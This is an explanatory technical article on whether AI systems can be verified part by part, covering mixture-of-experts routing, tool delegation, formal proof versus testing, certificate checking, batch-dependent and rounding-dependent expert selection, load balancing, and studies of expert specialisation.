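# Verifying the parts of AI systems that route work to experts or hand it to tools

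## What it means to verify one part of an AI system

Some AI systems divide their work among parts. A mixture-of-experts model sends each fragment of text through only a few of its many sub-networks. A tool-using system pairs a language model with outside programs, such as a calculator or a database, and the model hands them the subtasks they do better. Developers adopted the first design mainly to save computation, and the second mainly because language models make mistakes in arithmetic and logic and lack up-to-date facts. Both designs also suggest that people might make AI more trustworthy by verifying its parts one at a time, or at least the part that does the difficult work.

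How much verifying one part of an AI system would achieve depends on what the parts are and on what "verify" means. Engineers use the word for several activities that give very different levels of assurance.

### The parts of a language model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and revises it in a series of steps called layers. In the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, a layer has two components. The attention component brings in information from the hidden states of other tokens. The feed-forward network then works on one token's hidden state at a time. Each component computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

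new hidden state = old hidden state + attention update + feed-forward update

After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine which token comes next.

The simplest feed-forward network multiplies the hidden state by a table of learned numbers (weights) to get a longer list, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second table to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are called neurons. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network of an ordinary layer with several parallel ones, called experts. A small learned function, the router, scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to those with the highest scores.

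Inspection would be easy if each neuron were monosemantic, meaning that it responded to a single concept. Many neurons are polysemantic and respond to several unrelated concepts. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, a study of what experts do, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) attribute this to superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The network gives each concept its own direction, and these directions are nearly perpendicular. A space of a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand exactly perpendicular directions, but it has room for far more that are almost perpendicular. As a result, concepts interfere with each other slightly and don't match up neatly with individual neurons.

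Researchers usually undo the mixture with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on recorded neuron activity. It converts each activity pattern into a much longer list of candidate features, under a penalty that keeps nearly all of them at zero, and learns to rebuild the original pattern from the few that remain. When this works, a single feature often matches a single concept. The method takes a lot of computation because every layer needs its own autoencoder, and the rebuilt pattern only approximates the original. Someone must still work out what each feature stands for.

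### A component and its specification

The quality standard ISO 9000:2015, as cited in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines verification as confirmation by objective evidence that something fulfils specified requirements. Verifying a component therefore means showing that it meets a specification, an exact statement of what it must do. If nobody can write that specification, the component cannot be verified, however closely one studies it.

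Sorting a list of numbers is a convenient example because the specification is short. In *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, Beckert, Sanders and colleagues specify a fast Java sorting routine in eight lines. Given an array below a certain length, the routine must finish without an error, leave each entry no larger than the next, keep exactly the original numbers in some order, and change nothing else in memory. The requirement to keep the original numbers is easy to forget, but without it, a routine that overwrote the array with zeros would meet the specification.

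Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained small transformers to meet essentially the same requirement as the Java routine. The input was typically 16 different whole numbers, drawn at random from a fixed range, and the network had to write them out from smallest to largest. Training adjusted the network's weights until the outputs were correct, so its sorting procedure is whatever those weights compute, not something a programmer wrote.

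### Four activities that share the name

The most common activity is testing on samples: run the component on inputs whose correct outputs are known, and compare. The sorting networks passed this test completely, with 100% accuracy on random lists of the training length. Yet they had learned two different procedures, depending on the random numbers from which training started. In one set of 100 networks, 26 relied on both of their attention components and the rest on only the first. Gatmiry and colleagues found that networks of the second type fail on lists of consecutive integers, such as a shuffled run from 40 to 55. Random sampling almost never produces such a list. For lists of 32 numbers they put the frequency of a fully consecutive one at 10<sup>−39</sup>, while training used roughly 250 million lists per network. The weakness starts to matter when the lists get longer. Sixteen numbers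 drawn from 1 to 256 lie about 15 apart on average, but the gaps shrink as more numbers come from the same range, and the networks that had trouble with close neighbours then failed on ordinary random lists too. (Networks with two attention "heads", parallel lookups within one attention component, did not have this problem with length.)

Testing on samples can miss bugs in conventional software too. TimSort was the standard sorting routine in Java, Android and Python, and ran on billions of devices. Years of use had tested it on an enormous sample of inputs, but when de Gouw and de Boer tried to prove it correct, they found that it was broken. *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken* (2015) describes the conditions under which the Java version crashes and provides a repaired one.

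A second activity is explaining in words how the component works. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025) builds on an earlier finding that, in a one-layer sorting transformer, each number attends mainly to the number slightly larger than itself. Because the network can attend to the whole unsorted list at every step, this picks out the smallest number still to be written. The explanation gives researchers insight into the mechanism and helps them guess where trouble might lie. But it is weak evidence of correctness, because it fits networks that fail to sort consecutive integers as well as networks that succeed. In the failing networks, Gatmiry and colleagues saw much the same pattern. Attention falls mostly on the right number and partly on a few larger ones nearby, and later components apparently select among these candidates.

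Proof is much more demanding. It covers every input in a stated region, including inputs that nobody thought of trying. For the Java routine, that region is every array of up to 2<sup>31</sup> − 256 integers. Beckert and colleagues used KeY, a program that turns Java code and its specification into logical formulas and helps derive one from the other. Verifying the 900 lines of code took about four person-months and a million proof steps, some 4,000 of them by hand. The work exposed a bug that kept the original version from ever stopping when given an array with one value repeated many times. The result rests on assumptions, such as that the computer does not run out of memory. Strictly speaking, it also depends on a correct compiler, operating system and processor, as McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) point out about program proofs in general in *Certifying Algorithms*.

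Proofs about neural networks exist too, for smaller regions and smaller networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest between programs that attempt such proofs. Each task consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit. In a typical task, the program tries to prove that the network's classification of a single picture stays the same when every pixel can change by up to some small amount. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, handles all the allowed inputs at once by computing lower and upper bounds for the neurons in each layer in turn, through to the output. If the output bounds are too loose to settle the question, it splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. It may end with a proof, a counterexample, or no answer if time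 runs out.

The largest network in the 2026 contest had 138 million weights, and large language models can have more than a thousand times as many. Transformers are especially hard for these methods. The two image transformers in one benchmark had two and three layers because the proposers had shrunk them to make proof feasible. For the sorting network, a natural region would be all lists of 16 different numbers from 1 to 256. There are about 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> such lists, too many to try one by one, but a successful proof would cover them all, including the consecutive runs. A failed proof might produce one of those runs as a counterexample.

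The last activity leaves the component alone and checks a single answer. Namjoshi and Zuck (2025), in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, have a sorting program return, along with the sorted list, a record of the position from which each number came. A separate program, the checker, then confirms that

- no number in the output is smaller than the one before it;
- each number equals the input number at its recorded position;
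- the record uses every input position exactly once.

The work grows only in proportion to the length of the list. The record is a certificate, or evidence supplied with the answer, and the checker is short enough that Namjoshi and Zuck could prove it correct. A checker with such a proof is sound, meaning it never accepts a wrong list, even if the program that produced the list is faulty. It cannot guarantee that the next run will produce an acceptable answer.

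This works equally well for the trained network. Its numbers are all different, so the checker does not need a certificate. It can mark the input numbers in a table and confirm that the output has the right length, rises at every step and contains only marked numbers. The check would expose a network's errors on consecutive integers, although the user would still not have a sorted list. McConnell and colleagues argue that for complex tasks only programs that supply certificates are satisfactory. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) extends the idea to machine learning, with systems that return a checkable certificate along with each result. The difficulty is again the specification. Namjoshi and Zuck leave open how to certify a model whose task has no precise specification, and much of what people ask language models to do has none.

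### Dividing the work inside the model or outside it

An AI system can divide work among experts inside the model or hand it to tools outside it. The experts are parts of the model's own weights. Training shapes them together with the router, and nobody assigns them their jobs. A tool, such as a calculator or a sorting routine, is a separate program that people wrote for a known purpose, usually long before the model existed.

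An early proposal, *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), combined the two ideas. MRKL, pronounced "miracle", stands for Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language. In this design, from the company AI21 Labs, a router read each request and chose among a set of modules. Some modules were neural, such as a specialised language model, and others were symbolic, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database query. A request that suited none of them went to a general language model. The paper calls all these modules "experts", which can be confusing because they are complete programs, while the experts in a mixture-of-experts layer are sub-networks that work on single tokens.

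Two of the advantages Karpas and colleagues listed are still the main attractions of divided systems. Because developers train each module independently, they can add a new one without damaging the others. The system can also give a reason for its output, such as the paper's example, "1+1=2 because the calculator said so".

They also measured what the second advantage depends on. In their arithmetic experiments, the language model only had to extract the numbers and the operation from a question and the calculator did the rest, so every error was an extraction error. After training on one-digit problems alone, the MRKL system correctly answered every test addition of up to nine digits. GPT-3, a language model of the time, got about 26% of four-digit additions and 9% of five-digit ones right without a calculator. But when they trained the MRKL system only on numbers written as digits and tested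 it on numbers spelled out as words, its accuracy fell to about 16%, even though the calculator was the same.

### The two arguments

Modular proof has a good record in ordinary software. The proof of the Java sorting routine went method by method, a method being a named block of code that other code can call. Each has a contract, which fixes what must hold before it runs, what will hold afterwards, and which parts of memory it may change. A proof about one method can then rely on the contracts of the methods it calls and ignore how they work inside. The argument from modularity applies this pattern to a mixture-of-experts model:

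1. Each expert has a function that someone can state, precisely enough to serve as its specification.
2. Someone can separate the expert from the rest of the model, so that what they establish about it alone still holds when it runs in place.
3. Properties of the parts combine into a property of the whole.

If all three hold, people can verify the model expert by expert. Herbst and colleagues make a similar but weaker claim. They found that neurons inside experts are less polysemantic than those in ordinary feed-forward networks, and the router sends each expert only a restricted family of tokens. They therefore propose treating the whole expert as an interpretable module. Their proposal concerns explanation in words, while the argument above also covers verification in the stricter senses.

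The argument from delegation concerns a system that passes a question to a tool:

1. The tool is correct, so that its output meets its specification for every input it accepts.
2. The model translates the question faithfully into the tool's language, a step known as formalisation.
3. The answer that the system gives is the tool's answer.

It follows that the system's answer is correct. Ramírez and Alvarez (2026), in *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, build on this division of roles. A small language model translates the problem, sometimes wrongly, and a solver (a program that searches for values meeting a set of constraints) does the reasoning. They note that a solver can correctly solve the wrong problem, so the second premise needs its own justification.

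Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to list flights from cheapest to most expensive, and the assistant calls the Java sorting routine. The proof by Beckert and colleagues addresses the first premise. The second requires the assistant to pass on every fare, in one currency and with baggage fees included if the traveller meant to count them. The third requires the list on the traveller's screen to keep the order the routine returned, with each fare still beside its own flight.

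## How a router chooses experts

The argument from modularity is about experts, but a fact about one expert matters only for the tokens that reach it. In every mixture-of-experts layer, the router does a short calculation that determines which tokens reach which experts.

### One layer, step by step

Before the router acts, a normalisation step rescales the token's hidden state. Call the rescaled list of numbers h. The layer then works as follows:

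1. The router multiplies h by a learned table W that has one row for each expert. The result, s = Wh, is a list of scores, one per expert.
2. It keeps the k highest scores and ignores the rest.
3. It turns the remaining scores into weights. With the softmax function, the weight of a chosen expert i is g<sub>i</sub> = exp(s<sub>i</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(s<sub>j</sub>), where the sum runs over the chosen experts only. These weights are positive and add up to 1.
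4. Each chosen expert processes h, and the layer adds up their outputs E<sub>i</sub>(h), each multiplied by its weight. The other experts do not run at all.

Many layers also have shared experts, which process every token whatever the router does. The layer adds all of this to the hidden state it started from:

new hidden state = old hidden state + Σ g<sub>i</sub>E<sub>i</sub>(h) + outputs of any shared experts

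*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the routing equations in this form for Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The details differ in other models.

The router only multiplies h by a table, so a small change in h makes only a small change in the scores. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) prove that the distance between two tokens' hidden states limits how far apart their scores can be. They also confirm on five models that tokens with similar hidden states get similar scores. The hidden state carries context, so the same word can go to different experts in different texts. They compared the routing of the word "apple" in everyday and programming texts in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The first layer chose largely the same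 experts for both, and the overlap shrank in later layers.

### How a small change in a score can change the output a lot

Suppose a layer has four experts and k = 2. To keep the arithmetic short, let each expert's output be a single number.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.99 | −1.0 |
| Output | 1 | 4 | −4 | 0 |

The router chooses experts 1 and 2. Their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, so the layer outputs 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.81. If the third score rises from 0.99 to 1.01, expert 3 replaces expert 2, the weights hardly change, and the layer outputs 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × (−4) ≈ −0.35.

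The output jumps where two scores tie at the cutoff, because top-k routing replaces one expert with another there. If all four experts ran, with softmax weights over all four scores, the same change would move the output only from about 0.57 to 0.55. The size of the jump is the weight of the expert that drops out times the difference between its output and its replacement's, which here is about 0.27 × 8, or 2.15. A smaller change in the score does not make the jump smaller, as long as the score still crosses the tie. The output of an ordinary feed-forward network with the usual non-linear functions may change steeply, but it has no such jumps.

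*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a top-k layer as a piecewise rule. The rule divides the possible inputs into regions, each with its own set of active experts, and the boundaries are flat when the scores come from a simple table like W. The paper also proves that a top-k layer with enough experts can approximate any bounded continuous function as closely as one likes, even if every expert outputs a constant. Jumps at the boundaries therefore need not make a model inaccurate, but testing a layer at one point can give little information about a nearby point across a boundary.

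The jumps are usually smaller in real models than in this example. Real expert outputs are long lists of numbers that are rarely such exact opposites, and current models choose six or more experts, so the one nearest the cutoff tends to have a modest weight. How much the jumps matter has to be measured.

### Where designs differ

Many models replace the softmax with a sigmoid, which converts each score separately into a number between 0 and 1. The layer then usually divides each chosen expert's value by the total for the chosen experts. Sigmoid weights tend to be more even. In the example they would be about 0.55 and 0.45, and the output would jump from 2.36 to −1.27, further than before, because the expert at the cutoff has more weight. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company's latest series switched from the sigmoid to the square root of the softplus function, which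 has no upper limit.

Some layers skip the renormalisation over the chosen experts. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) gives a standard layer in which the softmax runs over all the routed experts and the chosen ones keep their shares. In the example, the two weights would be 0.56 and 0.21, and the output would go from 1.39 to −0.27. The weights now add up to less than 1. Their sum is even smaller when the scores are close together, which reduces the experts' combined contribution.

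Designers have also made experts smaller and more numerous. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) defines an expert's granularity as its width relative to the feed-forward network of an ordinary model, so an expert of granularity ½ is half as wide. Splitting experts lets the router combine them more finely with the same amount of computation. A router that chooses two of eight experts has 28 possible combinations. Cutting each expert into four and choosing eight of the resulting 32 raises that to about 10.5 million.

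*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey in Chinese, credits the DeepSeekMoE design of 2024 with combining fine-grained experts with shared ones. The shared experts are meant to hold knowledge that every token needs, so that the routed experts do not each have to store a copy. Theoretical work by He and colleagues supports this, finding that once a shared component has captured the common structure, the routed experts only have to learn the local differences. The survey also notes that fine-grained experts can work without shared ones, as in the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

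In Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, the routed experts also share two tables. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a study of how to run the model faster, the first table compresses the token's representation from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before the experts process it, and the second expands their combined output. An expert's contribution to the hidden state therefore depends on these tables as well as on the expert itself.

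Two variants avoid the tie at the cutoff. In the first three layers of DeepSeek-V4, a fixed formula selects experts using the token's number in the vocabulary rather than learned scores. This method, called hash routing, sends the same token to the same experts in every context. The other variant, which *Tying the Loop* (2026) mentions among recent research, replaces top-k selection with the ReLU function, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. An expert's weight then shrinks to zero before the expert drops out, so the output does not jump. The drawback is that the number of active experts varies from token to token.

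### Keeping all the experts in use

Training calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected the model's error, and adjusts the weights accordingly. An expert that did not run had no effect on the output, so training leaves it unchanged. The selection also provides no training signal. *Router Drift Control* (2026) explains that standard training treats the set of chosen experts as fixed and adjusts only those experts and their weights.

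If the router happens to favour a few experts early in training, those experts improve, and the router learns to favour them even more. The rest may never learn anything useful, leaving most of the model's parameters wasted. Uneven routing also slows the model down. Large models spread their experts over many processors; in one arrangement for Kimi K3, each of 32 processors holds 28 of a layer's experts. When some experts are much busier than others, most processors have to wait for the few that hold the busy ones.

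The traditional remedy is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises. Wang, Bhagia and Min write this load-balancing loss as

L<sub>LB</sub> = n Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>P<sub>i</sub>

where n is the number of routed experts, f<sub>i</sub> is the fraction of tokens that the router sends to expert i, and P<sub>i</sub> is the average probability that the softmax gives to expert i. With four experts and k = 2, perfectly even use means that every f<sub>i</sub> is ½ and every P<sub>i</sub> is ¼, and the loss is 2. If all tokens go to experts 1 and 2, with probability ½ each, the loss is 4. The fractions f<sub>i</sub> are counts and do not respond to small changes in the weights, but the probabilities P<sub>i</sub> do. Training can therefore lower the loss by shifting probability away from busy experts. A coefficient sets how much the penalty counts against the model's main task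 of predicting the next token.

The penalty also changes what the router responds to. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove, for a simplified version of the loss, that balancing pushes the router to ignore features shared by all the hidden states, since these would send every token to the same experts. They saw this effect in gpt-oss-20b, whose developers used a balancing loss, but not in Trinity-Mini-Base, whose developers did not. The two models also differ in training algorithm, so the comparison does not show that the balancing loss caused the difference.

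The number of tokens over which the training software computes the loss also matters. If the loss covers only a few documents, it pushes tokens from the same document towards many different experts, even when those tokens share a subject. Wang, Bhagia and Min avoided this by collecting the statistics across many processors, so that the balance had to hold only over a large and varied set of documents.

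To balance the load across experts, many recent models use adjustable biases instead of relying on a penalty. Each expert i has a bias b<sub>i</sub>. The router selects the experts with the highest s<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>i</sub>, but computes their weights from the scores s<sub>i</sub> alone. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek-AI changes the biases by 0.001 per step and keeps a very small balancing loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

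For Kimi K3, Moonshot replaced these gradual steps with a method called Quantile Balancing. According to Kimi's announcement of the model (2026), the method derives the allocation directly from the distribution of router scores, which removes a sensitive setting. Roughly, if an expert should receive 1.8% of tokens, the score that only 1.8% of tokens exceed determines how far its bias has to move. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter analysis, says Moonshot's report includes a proof that the method can in theory reach perfect balance. Developers are still weighing balance against quality. *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) studies the trade-off with training runs of up to 500 billion tokens.

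Biases spread tokens more evenly across the experts without changing the training objective, but they also make routing depend on more than how well an expert suits a token. In the four-expert example, a bias of 0.02 on expert 3 puts it ahead of expert 2 and changes the output from 1.81 to about −0.33. Using the router's choice as evidence of what an expert is for therefore requires accounting for the biases.

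### From the first mixtures to the models of 2026

Jacobs et al. introduced mixtures of experts in 1991. He et al. trace their development from there through a hierarchical version by Jordan and Jacobs in 1994. In the classical form, the gate gives every expert some weight, so all of them run on every input. In 2017 Shazeer et al. made the gate sparse, so that only the few experts with the highest scores run. A model could then have far more parameters without a matching increase in computation. Later systems such as GShard, Switch Transformer and Mixtral brought sparse layers to transformers.

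The table's figures come from the developers' own documents: DeepSeek-AI's report, the Kimi K3 model card, and *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model built for a South Korean government project. "Active" parameters are those used to process one token.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token | Shared experts | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
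| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 6 | 1 | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| A.X K2 | 256 | 8 | 1 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 2 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

A year before K3, Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) described a model with 1 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. That model's latest successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a further-trained K3 of the same size, and Moonshot released its weights in November 2026, according to IT之家 (IT Home), a Chinese technology news site. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a less sparse model, with 550 billion parameters, a tenth of them active.

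The number of active parameters reported for a model depends on what developers include. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 3.31 billion for its model without the table that turns input tokens into numbers, and 3.75 billion with it. The routed experts hold about 29.4 billion of the model's 31.7 billion parameters, or 93%. But the six experts chosen in each of the 23 mixture-of-experts layers supply only about 1.38 billion, or 42%, of the 3.31 billion parameters active on any one token. The rest belong to the shared experts, attention and other components, so even a perfect verification of every routed expert in this model would leave out more than half of the parameters that act on a token.

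The number of experts is also large, with more than 82,000 routed experts across Kimi K3's 92 mixture-of-experts layers. The dimensions in *GC-MoE K3* imply that each expert has about 33 million weights, roughly a quarter as many as the largest network in the 2026 neural-network verification contest. A single layer has about 7 × 10<sup>33</sup> possible sets of 16 experts. Checking every combination is therefore infeasible, although the experts could be checked one at a time given enough time.

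### When a route depends on other people's tokens

A server usually processes tokens from many users in one batch to make better use of the hardware. In the procedure described so far, each token gets its own k highest-scoring experts, whatever else is in the batch. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick call this token choice and say that most recent sparse models use it. Two other methods keep the load even across experts by letting a token's experts depend on the other tokens in the batch.

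Expert-choice routing reverses the selection by having each expert take a fixed number of tokens, the ones in the batch that score highest for it. Every expert then has the same amount of work, so developers need no balancing loss. But a token gets an expert only if it outscores enough of the other tokens in the batch, so some tokens may get many experts and others none.

Capacity limits keep token choice but cap the number of tokens each expert processes. A common cap is c × kT/n, for T tokens in the batch, n experts and a safety margin c of 1 or slightly more. Once an expert is full, it processes no further tokens, and a token whose chosen experts are all full passes through the layer with only its old hidden state and any shared experts' output. With eight tokens, four experts, k = 2 and c = 1, each expert has four places. If the token from the worked example is the fifth routed to expert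 2, only expert 1 processes it, and the output is 0.73 instead of 1.81 unless the layer recomputes the weights.

Under either method, the output depends on the whole batch. If other users' tokens can fill an expert's remaining capacity, testing one prompt at a time does not establish what the same prompt will produce on a busy server. A specification for such a layer would have to account for the other tokens in the batch.

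### When rounding changes the route

In theory, token choice without capacity limits removes this dependence, but it may remain when the model runs on a computer. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, if a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds their sum to 100, it gets 101.

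The sums inside a language model have thousands of terms, which the hardware divides among many processing units. Ma and colleagues explain that the software picks different low-level routines, called kernels, depending on the hardware, number format and batch size. The kernels are mathematically equivalent but add the terms in different orders. The batch size changes as users' requests come and go, which can change the last digits of a result.

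Such differences mostly stay small in an ordinary model, but in a mixture-of-experts model they can change which expert is chosen when the last expert inside the cutoff and the first one outside it have nearly equal scores. In the example, swapping the two took a change of just over 0.01, far more than a typical rounding error, but a model with hundreds of experts per layer and dozens of layers has many chances for much closer ties.

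Ma and colleagues measured how often this happens in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion parameters. They used SGLang, a program for running models, to generate the model's answers to 2,048 mathematics problems. Then they processed the same text with the same weights in Megatron, a program for training models. For a given token and layer, the two programs chose different experts about 10% of the time. About 94% of tokens went to different experts in at least one layer, and the average token did so in about six.

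The effect on the model's predictions was much smaller than these figures might suggest. The researchers compared the probabilities that the two programs gave to each token, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. The divergence was about 0.0015 for the model with routing and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B, which has no routing. Most changes of route therefore matter little, but a minority matter a lot. Tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the model with routing.

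The two models differ in size as well as design, so that comparison alone does not prove that routing is the cause. Stronger evidence came from forcing Megatron to use the experts that SGLang had chosen, which cut the divergence for the same mixture-of-experts model by about half, to 0.00075. These measurements compare two programs, and two runs of one program would normally differ less. But a change in batch size can set off the same process within a single program.

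A small difference in probability can have a large effect on a long answer. If it leads the model to pick a different token, that token becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Two runs may therefore match for a page and then diverge completely, even when the model always picks its most probable token.

### Fixed arithmetic and recorded routes

Developers have mostly tackled the problem because it disturbs reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes answers and learns from a score. One program usually generates the answers, and another recomputes their probabilities and adjusts the weights. If the routes differ, the second program adjusts experts that took no part in writing the answer. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) explains that this undermines the training method, which relies on the approximation that the two programs represent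 nearly the same model. RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a system for such training, warns that these mismatches can corrupt the training signal without producing an error.

One solution is to fix the order of the arithmetic. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek-AI wrote batch-invariant kernels, which give the same result for a token, bit for bit, wherever it sits in a batch. Splitting a long sum across processing units is a common way to speed up small batches, but it can change the order of addition. DeepSeek-AI stopped doing this for most matrix multiplications and recovered the lost speed by other means. Attention uses two kernels, one for full loads and one for the remainder, and both add in the same order. In training, processing units used to add their results to a shared total as they finished. Now each writes to its own storage, and a final step adds the results in a fixed order.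 DeepSeek-AI reports minimal loss of speed.

Ma and colleagues recorded the routes instead. Their method, Rollout Routing Replay, saves which experts the generating program selected for each token in each layer, and makes the training program use the same ones. The training program still computes the weights g<sub>i</sub> from its own scores, so the router can keep learning. Replay slowed training by 3.45%. In one comparison, training with GRPO, a standard algorithm, collapsed at step 120. Across their experiments, replay prevented such collapses.

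Replay helped less in *Relax* (2026), which tested it on the same Qwen3 model in two training systems. In both, replay reduced the mismatch in log probabilities by about 38%, but the model's scores improved along the same path with or without it. Routing mismatch evidently doesn't always ruin a training run.

A replayed run also does not copy the original exactly. It selects the same experts, but *Stale but Stable* (2026) notes that the hidden states, router scores and expert weights may still differ. *Router Drift Control* shows that replay also introduces an error. Once training has changed the router, the current model might choose other experts, yet the adjustments still go to the recorded ones. Replay also depends on an accurate record, which *T1* (2026) reports its developers had to keep aligned over conversations with many turns.

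DeepSeek-AI has also deliberately separated the choice of experts from the current model. During training, DeepSeek-V4 had sudden rises in error, which routing seemed to make worse. The developers traced the rises to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers. Their remedy, Anticipatory Routing, uses a slightly older version of the network to choose the experts and the current version for the rest of the calculation. This adds about 20% to the running time, so the system switches it on only after such a rise and later returns to normal. The developers say they do not fully understand why it works.

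### What it takes to reproduce a run

The published weights and the original prompt do not fully determine the output of a model with routing. Reproducing that output to the last bit also requires the same software, number format, type of hardware and random numbers used to pick tokens, along with either batch-invariant kernels or the original batch. DeepSeek-AI's kernels provide batch invariance only to people who use them, not to someone who runs the same weights with another program or compresses the weights to fit a smaller machine.

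The jumps remain even when results are perfectly reproducible. With fixed arithmetic, a near-tie always resolves the same way for the same input, but a slightly different input can still change which experts the router chooses. This matters for proofs that cover a range of inputs.

Where exact repetition is impractical, recording the route is often feasible. For Kimi K3, the record consists of 16 expert numbers for each of 92 layers, or 1,472 per token. At two bytes each, that comes to about 3 kilobytes per token, or 3 gigabytes for a text that fills the model's million-token window. The record is most useful when someone investigates a particular answer. If an investigator reruns the prompt alone on a quiet machine, the router may not choose the same experts as it did on a busy server, and only a record made at the time can show which experts produced the original answer.

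## Whether an expert has a function that can be stated

The argument from modularity depends on each expert having a function that someone can state precisely. The word "expert" suggests that one sub-network handles medicine, another mathematics and another Spanish. Four studies from 2026 looked for such functions in real models and reached conclusions that seem to conflict. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, conclude that a typical expert handles a collection of unrelated things. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that patterns of expert use often defy human interpretation. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, locate the meaning in the sequence of experts that a token passes through rather than in any single expert. Much of the conflict arises because their methods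 measured different things.

### Domains, tasks and unrelated inputs

An expert shows domain specialisation if it handles one subject, such as medical text. It shows task specialisation if it performs one narrow operation whatever the subject, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, the notation for typesetting mathematics. Superposed specialisation, a term from Lasy and colleagues, means that one expert handles several unrelated kinds of input.

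They reason that many categories must share an expert, because text contains far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts. If experts specialised by domain, related categories such as anatomy and diseases would share one. But there is reason to expect the opposite, because categories that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. Load balancing over small batches also favours this, because it spreads related tokens across experts.

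Tests have found little evidence for the simplest form of domain specialisation. Lasy and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens through gpt-oss-20b, drawn from 16 sources that included scientific papers, legal documents, code and web pages. For each expert and source, they divided the source's share of the expert's tokens by its share of all tokens. The ratios clustered around 1, although some experts favoured particular sources. If experts specialised by source, most ratios would be near zero and a few would be very high. Mixtral's developers had found much the same in their model in 2024. Sources are only a rough stand-in for subjects, so experts could still specialise in domains that cut across sources.

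Routers do give some experts more weight on one language than on another. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared the average weight that routers gave each expert on Hebrew and on English text. In a Qwen model, 56.2% of experts leaned towards one language by more than the study's threshold of 0.1, and in a Nemotron model about a quarter did. But an expert that leans towards Hebrew may still process a lot of English, and the preference doesn't show what the expert does with either language. Lasy and colleagues similarly note that an expert may fire often on Spanish text even though Spanish is a small part of its work.

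### Concepts in single neurons

Herbst and colleagues build their case for task specialisation from the neurons up. They used k-sparse probing, which tests how few neurons are enough to recognise a concept. Their 58 concepts covered parts of speech, LaTeX, programming code and simple properties of text, for example whether a token is a verb, part of a superscript or all capitals. For each concept, the procedure was:

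1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. When probing an expert, keep only the tokens that the router sends to it.
2. For every neuron, compare its average activation on the examples with its average on the other tokens. Keep the k neurons with the largest difference.
3. Train a simple classifier on those k activations using three quarters of the tokens, and test it on the remaining quarter.

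They scored the classifier with F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where precision P is the fraction of its "yes" answers that are right and recall R is the fraction of true examples it finds. A high score at k = 1 means one neuron is enough to pick out the concept.

Herbst and colleagues probed every layer of six ordinary models, and every layer and expert of six mixture-of-experts models. For each concept, they reported the best result in the model. Single neurons in experts often scored close to 1, while ordinary models usually needed several neurons to match that. OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model with 64 experts per layer, scored higher than an ordinary model of the same family with seven times as many active parameters. Models that use a smaller fraction of their experts on each token also scored higher. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128, scored higher than Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8.

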